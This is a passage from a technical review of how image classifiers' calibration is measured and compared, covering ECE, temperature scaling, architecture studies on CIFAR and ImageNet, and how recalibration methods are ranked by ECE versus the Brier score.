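Within one family of networks, wider versions had a lower ECE before temperature scaling, but the narrowest version had the lowest ECE after scaling. The noise floor for 5,000 images is about 1.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the narrowest version's lead is probably real.

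Networks can be overconfident without batch normalisation too. Grathwohl and colleagues removed it from a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and the network was still highly overconfident on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 74.2%. When they trained the same architecture to model the distribution of the images as well as their labels, it became almost perfectly calibrated as measured by ECE, but its accuracy fell to 72.2%.

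### Log loss can get worse while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues also followed the ResNet-110 with stochastic depth through training on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then began to rise again because the network was overfitting in its probabilities, but test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

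The temperature needed to correct the network's confidence rose throughout training, which fits this account. As the network's confidence on training images increased, its confidence on test images rose faster than its test accuracy.

The stopping point therefore affects published ECEs. The lowest validation loss and the lowest validation error came at different points in the same training run. Saving the network with the lowest error usually gives a more overconfident model than saving the one with the lowest loss, even though the reported architecture and training procedure would be the same.

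### A study of 117,702 networks

Five networks are too few to separate the effect of architecture from chance. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 39,234 architectures from NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks built for research on automatic architecture design. Each architecture was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken 120-class version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 trained networks. Of the architectures, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect and 32,768 differ in the number of filters per layer.

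They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

The ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100. It had no correlation with the ranking on the small ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate architectures that correlation was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet matched somewhat better. Tao and colleagues found the same weak agreement between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings for six standard convolutional networks, each trained with three loss functions. A low ECE on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that an architecture will be well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

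The correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 was nearly zero. Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned eleven ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers on each dataset and again found little correlation. They conclude that well-calibrated networks do not necessarily remain better calibrated than others after recalibration.

Noise probably accounts for part of this result. Tao and colleagues used 2,000 of the official test images to fit the temperature and 8,000 to measure ECE, and many scaled networks are probably close to the noise floor. After scaling, even the rankings with 100 and 500 bins barely correlated, although both used the same predictions. If changing the bins can reorder the networks this much, a correlation near zero does not show that their true calibration errors are unrelated.

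The median ECE also depends on the number of bins. The scaled values roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, while the unscaled values changed much less.

Among CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower ECE. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. But an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which is 10% at 90% accuracy and 6% at 94%, and this limit accounts for some of the correlation. The ratio of ECE to error rate would be a better test. There was no such correlation across all the networks, including the less accurate ones.

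The effect of size also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose over the smallest sizes and then fell as the networks grew, but on the small ImageNet it kept rising, from about 3% to 8%, as the layers became wider. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw a simple link between size and miscalibration partly because they studied only successful architectures.

Choosing an architecture for its calibration brought little benefit. Three search algorithms found CIFAR-10 networks with ECEs of 4.15% to 4.25% when they optimized accuracy alone, and 3.90% to 4.23% when they optimized a score that strongly favoured calibration. By comparison, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of every CIFAR-10 network that Guo and colleagues tested by more than 2 points.

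### Newer architectures, mostly on ImageNet

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of newer designs. It covers 180 models from 16 families but tests them on ImageNet and related datasets, not on CIFAR. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues concluded that calibration was no longer getting worse in newer, more accurate networks.

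Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE and a lower error rate. At the same accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, so size alone does not explain the difference in calibration.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between model families either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the smaller BiT model had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, and the larger one had 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. They suspect that architecture matters, particularly the assumptions about neighbouring pixels built into convolutions. This is plausible, but the families also differ in their training procedures.

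The small values include some noise, because the study used 100 equal-mass bins for 40,000 test images. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 1.6% in this setup, so the similar values of 1.82% and 1.85% are weaker evidence of equal calibration than they appear.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some still newer models were instead underconfident on ImageNet, with confidence lower than their accuracy. These models were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. Because they are underconfident, their ECE can exceed their error rate.

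| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

The vision transformer looks much better calibrated than ConvNeXt before temperature scaling and slightly worse after it. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 76.8%, and a temperature below 1 removes most of the gap between its confidence and accuracy.

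Hekler and colleagues did not determine why the newer models are underconfident, but they list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) and regularisation as possible causes. When they fine-tuned several of the architectures on four medical datasets, ResNet and ConvNeXt had lower error and ECE than the transformers on all four. The advantage that Minderer and colleagues found for vision transformers did not carry over to medical images, and there is no reason to assume it carries over to CIFAR.

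### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) studied the training process instead of the architecture in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*. They trained a small non-convolutional network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and measured its ECE and sharpness throughout training. Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights change in the most sensitive direction.

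On the training images, ECE and sharpness both rose early in training, peaked at about the same time and then fell. On the test images, the relationship between them depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The table gives their average correlation over four learning rates.

| Optimiser | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
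| SAM, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The test correlation for Muon varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 across learning rates, so it is indistinguishable from zero. With Muon, ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to the very large margins Muon produced on the training images, where the margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The network was then overconfident about test images that it misclassified. This resembles the overfitting of log loss that Guo and colleagues described.

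Their theory gives ECE and sharpness upper limits that depend on the same quantity. Let $m$ be the smallest margin that remains when someone perturbs the image slightly. For $K$ classes,

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,E\left[e^{-m}\right].$$

The limit is very loose on test images. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so its $e^{-m}$ is greater than 1, and the average of $e^{-m}$ over the test images exceeds the error rate. For ResNet-110, with ten classes and 6.21% error, the limit is above 55%. Two quantities can share such a limit without rising and falling together, as the AdamW and Muon results show.

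The experiments show that the optimiser can affect the relationship between training and test calibration, but they used a small network without convolutions, so they provide little evidence about how much this matters for a ResNet. ECE on the training images therefore cannot replace ECE on the test images.

### Why tables for the same architecture disagree

Four sources give calibration errors for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, trained in the ordinary way:

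| Source | Measure | Before scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ECE, 15 bins | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* | ECE, 10 bins | 14.22% | 0.74% |
| Vasilev and D'yakonov | ECE, 15 bins | 19.76% | 5.63% |
| Sun and colleagues | $L_2$, bins of width 0.02 | 20.28% | 5.84% |

The differences in ECE before scaling are too large to be explained by the number of bins or by sampling noise. In *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations*, going from 5 to 100 bins changed the unscaled ECE by only 0.03 points. With 5,000 test images, sampling noise is about 0.6 points for Vasilev and D'yakonov's network, whose ECE is 3.2 points higher than the one Guo and colleagues reported. That network is also more accurate, at 76.44% against 72.17%, so the two trained networks must differ.

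The choice of norm could explain why Sun and colleagues report a higher value than Guo and colleagues for this ResNet. The squared $L_2$ error cannot exceed the ECE times the largest gap. Guo and colleagues found a largest gap of 35.5%, so the $L_2$ error of their ResNet could be as high as 24.2% with the same bins. For DenseNet-40, however, the same calculation gives a maximum of 14.9%, and Sun and colleagues report 20.35%. Narrower bins would have to raise the measured error a lot to explain that difference, so the two DenseNets probably differ too.

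Vasilev and D'yakonov provide a cleaner comparison because they measured two trained copies of each architecture in the same way. The copies came from different public repositories, one of which accompanies the focal-loss work of Mukhoti and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 network | Error | ECE before scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, first repository | 6.08% | 1.86% | 1.64% |
| DenseNet-121, second repository | 5.08% | 4.53% | 1.64% |
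| ResNet-50, first repository | 6.56% | 2.50% | 1.67% |
| ResNet-50, second repository | 4.98% | 4.26% | 1.41% |

The second DenseNet has 2.4 times the ECE of the first, although it makes fewer mistakes. After temperature scaling, the two have the same ECE, so the original gap came almost entirely from a difference in average overconfidence. Differences in augmentation, training length or checkpoint choice could each produce that gap, and their effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

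The ranking of architectures depends on which copies are compared. DenseNet-121 has a lower ECE than ResNet-50 with the first copies and a higher one with the second. Neither difference is much larger than the noise for 5,000 images.

Training loss can matter more than architecture. In the second repository, four CIFAR-100 architectures trained with log loss have unscaled ECEs from 16.28% to 20.90%. Replacing log loss with the strongest version of focal loss lowered the ECE of one of them, a 26-layer Wide ResNet, from 16.28% to 2.20%. The difference is smaller after temperature scaling, with ECEs of 4.79% for log loss and 3.62% for focal loss.

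ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the same Wide ResNet had an ECE of 3.25% with ordinary log loss and 4.33% with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to 0.955. Its accuracy with label smoothing was 95.66%, so if it were overconfident in every bin, its average confidence would be 99.99%, far above that target. It is much more likely to be underconfident, with an average confidence near 91%, while the log loss version is probably overconfident.

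The name "Wide ResNet-32", used by Guo and colleagues, can also mislead because it gives the network's depth but not its width. That network has an error rate of 28.00% on CIFAR-100, while this 26-layer Wide ResNet has 21.74%.

### What a comparable table must state

Each row should give the error rate and average confidence next to ECE. The error rate shows how large ECE could have been, and the average confidence shows whether the network is mainly overconfident or underconfident. Each row should report ECE before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature, because scaling often changes how the networks rank by ECE.

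The table also needs to describe the measurement:

- the norm, and whether an $L_2$ value is the root or the square
- the number and type of bins, with results for at least one other number of bins after scaling
- the number of test images, and the noise floor for each network
- the number of images used to fit the temperature, and whether they came from the training or test set

A comparison of calibration across architectures should report each network's depth, width, pretraining data, augmentation, training loss, weight decay, optimiser, training length and checkpoint selection rule. A claim about architectures also requires several training runs of each one from different random starting points, and an interval for the difference in ECE.

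Publishing the predictions solves many of these problems. A reader can recompute top-label ECE with any bins or norm from a file that lists the 10,000 confidences and whether each prediction was correct. With the logits, a reader can also refit the temperature. Hekler and colleagues released their models' outputs, so anyone can compare those networks with others using the same measure.

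## Comparing recalibration methods: why a lower ECE can mislead

Researchers usually compare recalibration methods on stored predictions. They run a trained network once on the CIFAR validation and test images and save its outputs. Then they fit each method on the validation outputs, apply it to the test outputs, and prefer the one with the lowest ECE. Guo and colleagues used this procedure to argue for temperature scaling, and many later papers have reused the same saved outputs, such as those Kull and colleagues released in 2019.

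Comparing recalibration methods by ECE takes little compute and is repeatable, but the method with the lower ECE is not always better. The difference may come from estimation error, the method may work in a similar way to ECE itself, or it may have discarded information. Nixon and colleagues argued in 2019 that recalibration methods that had done well on ECE "cannot be properly evaluated via ECE".

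### Picking the wrong method

Roelofs and colleagues tested how often ECE leads to the right choice of recalibration method. For each of ten networks, they chose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, first by the lowest binned ECE and then by the lowest calibration error under their monotonic sweep. The table shows how often each choice matched the one made using a reference estimate.

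| Networks | Matches for binned ECE | Matches for the monotonic sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Four on CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4 |
| Four on CIFAR-100 | 1 | 3 |
| Two on ImageNet | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 3 | 7 |

Binned ECE did no better than guessing, since a random choice among three methods would match the reference for 3.3 of the ten networks on average. But the reference was itself an estimate, which Roelofs and colleagues computed from the same kind of fitted curves as in their simulations, a beta distribution for the confidences and a rising curve for accuracy. They chose each accuracy curve from twelve candidates using the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

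The monotonic sweep also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which may partly explain why it matched the reference so often. A smooth beta distribution describes histogram binning's output poorly if that output has only a few distinct values. The fits were rough even before recalibration, when the simulated and real binned errors differed by more than one percentage point for every CIFAR network. Competing methods on CIFAR-10 often differ from each other by less than that.

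The sweep's lead of seven to three comes from four networks. If the two estimators were equally good, a four-to-zero split in either direction would still happen one time in eight. The table also records only matches, so it doesn't show whether a wrong choice made calibration much worse or only slightly worse. Binned ECE and the sweep chose different methods for at least four of the ten networks, and that finding does not depend on the reference.

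ECE can also misstate how much a method helps. Its upward bias is larger after recalibration than before, which makes the measured improvement too small. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a true ECE of 4.6% before recalibration and zero after. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, the noise floor is about 0.5%, so the measured improvement is about 4.1 points. With 2,500 images, the floor doubles and the measured improvement falls to about 3.6 points. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) reports experiments with temperature scaling and two more flexible relatives, in which the usual estimators could substantially overstate or understate the improvement, depending on the size of the test set.

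### Binning methods and binned ECE

Histogram binning directly adjusts the gap between confidence and accuracy that binned ECE measures. It sets the confidence in each bin to the accuracy of the validation images in that bin. If the test predictions stay grouped in the same way, the only remaining gap is the chance difference between validation and test accuracy.

Histogram binning can also lower the noise floor. The perfectly calibrated classifier similar to CIFAR-10 has a floor of 0.41%. If a recalibration method gave all 800 images outside the top bin a confidence of 0.5, and exactly half of those predictions were correct, the images would share one bin and the floor would drop to about 0.22%. ECE would be lower on average, but the confidence scores would no longer distinguish a prediction with an 85% chance of being right from one with a 15% chance.

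Vasilev and D'yakonov's measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Their main comparison of recalibration methods covers 13 networks. Histogram binning had the lowest ECE for 11 of them, but the highest (worst) Brier score for all 13, higher even than the uncalibrated network's. The table shows one of those networks, a DenseNet-161, and a DenseNet-121 from their second group of networks.

| Recalibration | DenseNet-161: ECE | Brier score | DenseNet-121: ECE | Brier score |
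|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11% | 0.102 | 4.53% | 0.094 |
| Histogram binning | 1.08% | 0.107 | 0.38% | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.64% | 0.098 | 1.24% | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.68% | 0.103 | 1.64% | 0.084 |

For the DenseNet-121, histogram binning cut ECE by more than 90% but did not improve the Brier score. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, yet it had the lowest or tied for the lowest Brier score on all 13 networks in the main comparison, so steps are not harmful in themselves. Isotonic regression fits its boundaries to the data, while histogram binning here used 20 fixed bins for each class.

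On CIFAR-100, histogram binning had a higher ECE than temperature scaling for all 15 networks in the main comparison. Vasilev and D'yakonov fitted the binning separately for each class, with very few validation examples of each class to learn from, and then rescaled the results to sum to one.

### An example where ECE falls and the Brier score rises

Suppose a classifier produces only three confidences on 10,000 test images, and the observed accuracy at each confidence equals the true accuracy. One recalibration method uses two bins, above and below 0.9, and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Another applies a smooth curve that gets all three accuracies slightly wrong but still gives each group a different confidence. The Brier score here is the top-label version.

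| | Accuracy | Original confidence | Two-bin method | Smooth method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 images | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 images | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 images | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| **ECE** | | 0.026 | 0 | 0.011 |
| **Calibration error (squared)** | | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| **Refinement error** | | 0.0633 | 0.0713 | 0.0633 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.0641 | 0.0713 | 0.0634 |

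The two-bin method has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is worse than with no recalibration. It removes a calibration error of 0.0008 but adds 0.0080 to the refinement error, because it gives the same confidence to labels that are right 80% of the time and labels that are right only 40% of the time. Someone who accepts labels with a confidence above 0.7 would have accepted the 80% group before recalibration but would now reject both groups.

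*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* takes this to the extreme on a real network, a vision transformer for ImageNet. Its authors, Chidambaram and Ge, measured the network's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that one number as the confidence for every other image. They left the labels alone and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. These are the results on 40,000 test images:

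| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| One confidence for all images | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant confidence would rank first by a wide margin in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers report little else. They recommend always reporting log loss or the Brier score as well, though they do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

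### Post-Hoc Improvement

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) ranks recalibration methods by how much they lower the Brier score. It covers 1,791 experiments, according to its own table. Each pairs one model with one dataset and includes stored predictions for validation and test examples. All but 41 use tabular data. Of those 41, 20 are vision experiments with more than two classes, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, birds, skin lesions and retinal scans; eight use ImageNet; and 13 have two classes, including five in which CIFAR-10 networks separate animals from vehicles.

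The main measure is Post-Hoc Improvement, the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it:

$$\Phi = \text{Brier}_{\text{before}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{after}}.$$

Better refinement can also lower the Brier score, but recalibration cannot improve refinement. The argument has four steps:

1. A recalibration function receives only the network's output. If two images have the same list of probabilities, they still have the same list afterwards.
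2. The function can therefore keep groups of images with equal outputs apart or merge them, but it can never split a group.
3. If it keeps all the groups apart, as temperature scaling does, the refinement error stays the same.
4. If it merges groups, the refinement error stays the same or rises. For a class with frequency $a$ in a group, the refinement error is $a(1-a)$, which is a concave function, so its value at an average of frequencies is at least the average of its values. Merging equal groups with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.4 raises it from 0.20 to 0.24.

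Writing $C$ for the calibration error and $R$ for the refinement error of the Brier score gives

$$\Phi = (C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}).$$

The second bracket is never negative, so $\Phi$ cannot be larger than the true reduction in calibration error. A positive $\Phi$ therefore means that calibration has improved, apart from sampling noise. For temperature scaling, a case Gruber and Buettner had already analysed in 2022, $\Phi$ equals the reduction exactly.

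$\Phi$ is practical because we can measure it without estimating the calibration error itself. The Brier score is a simple average over the test images, so the measured $\Phi$ is unbiased for a test set of any size.

### Results for vision models

Berta and colleagues compared 19 recalibration methods and the uncalibrated predictions. A method's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats on the Brier score, averaged over the experiments. In the 20 multiclass vision experiments, structured matrix scaling had the highest win rate, close to 0.95, while the uncalibrated predictions had a win rate below 0.2.

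Structured matrix scaling applies the same linear transformation as ordinary matrix scaling, which has 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100, but prevents overfitting by adding penalties that depend on the number of classes and validation examples. Ordinary matrix scaling had the lowest average improvement. The table gives average improvements for eight methods, with the Brier score multiplied by 100 and the other columns in percentage points. Negative values mean the method made the score worse.

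| Method | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Bayesian binning | 0.89 | 5.56 | 0.03 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width | 0.29 | 5.12 | −0.62 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

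Vector scaling gives each class its own scale factor and offset, and Bayesian binning averages over many sets of bins. Structured matrix scaling has the lead, and Berta and colleagues developed it themselves, but they have published the predictions and the code, so others can check the result.

Equal-mass histogram binning lowered ECE by 6.69 points but also lowered accuracy by 10.92 points. Its average effect on the Brier score is uncertain (−5.10 ± 6.65, 95% interval), but the loss of accuracy is clear. A calculation for CIFAR-100 suggests why accuracy falls. With 5,000 validation images and ten bins per class, each bin holds 500 images, but only about 50 images belong to any one class, so the method can assign a class a probability of at most about 0.1 before rescaling. An image falls in the top bin for ten classes on average, so the true class often nearly ties with several others.

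On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same method lowered accuracy by 73.73 points but improved ECE by 2.84 points, presumably because confidence fell sharply along with accuracy.

ECE favors binning methods most clearly on tabular data with two classes. In both of those benchmarks, which include 1,146 experiments, the four binning methods took the top four places for improvement in ECE but came between 15th and 20th out of 20 on the Brier score. In the multiclass vision experiments, however, the three binning methods ranked 11th, 15th and 16th on ECE, and structured matrix scaling came first on both measures.

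### Where the Brier score is the wrong guide

Post-Hoc Improvement is higher when the full list of probabilities is better calibrated. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could differ for top-label calibration alone, and their multiclass vision experiments give slight evidence of this. Temperature scaling achieved 97% of structured matrix scaling's improvement in ECE but only 79% of its improvement in the Brier score. It ranked fourth on ECE and eighth on the Brier score. Someone who needs only a reliable confidence for the top label may therefore gain little from structured matrix scaling, which is more complicated.

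Switching to the top-label Brier score does not fully solve this, because the argument about refinement no longer holds. Temperature scaling can give different confidences to images that had the same one. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but scaling with $T = 2$ changes it to 0.55 for the first and 0.46 for the second. If the predicted labels are right more often in one case than in the other, the refinement error of the confidence can fall. A lower top-label Brier score could then come from better refinement instead of better calibration.

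The choice of proper score also affects the comparison. In the multiclass vision experiments, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but worsened the average log loss. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because log loss can be infinite, but a user who cares most about confident mistakes might prefer log loss.

Post-Hoc Improvement can also be used only to compare corrections of the same model. Two different networks start with different refinement errors, so their Brier scores can't be used to tell which is better calibrated. Vasilev and D'yakonov measured CIFAR-10 networks before recalibration and found a Brier score of 0.069 for a Wide ResNet and 0.102 for a DenseNet-121. The Wide ResNet's lower score reflects its higher accuracy (96.12% against 93.92%), but its ECE was also higher (3.25% against 1.86%).

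$\Phi$ also does not measure the error that remains after recalibration. After an improvement of 0.05, a classifier could be perfectly calibrated or still have a large gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE does estimate that gap, in percentage points of confidence. Berta and colleagues still report it as a diagnostic but do not use it to rank methods.
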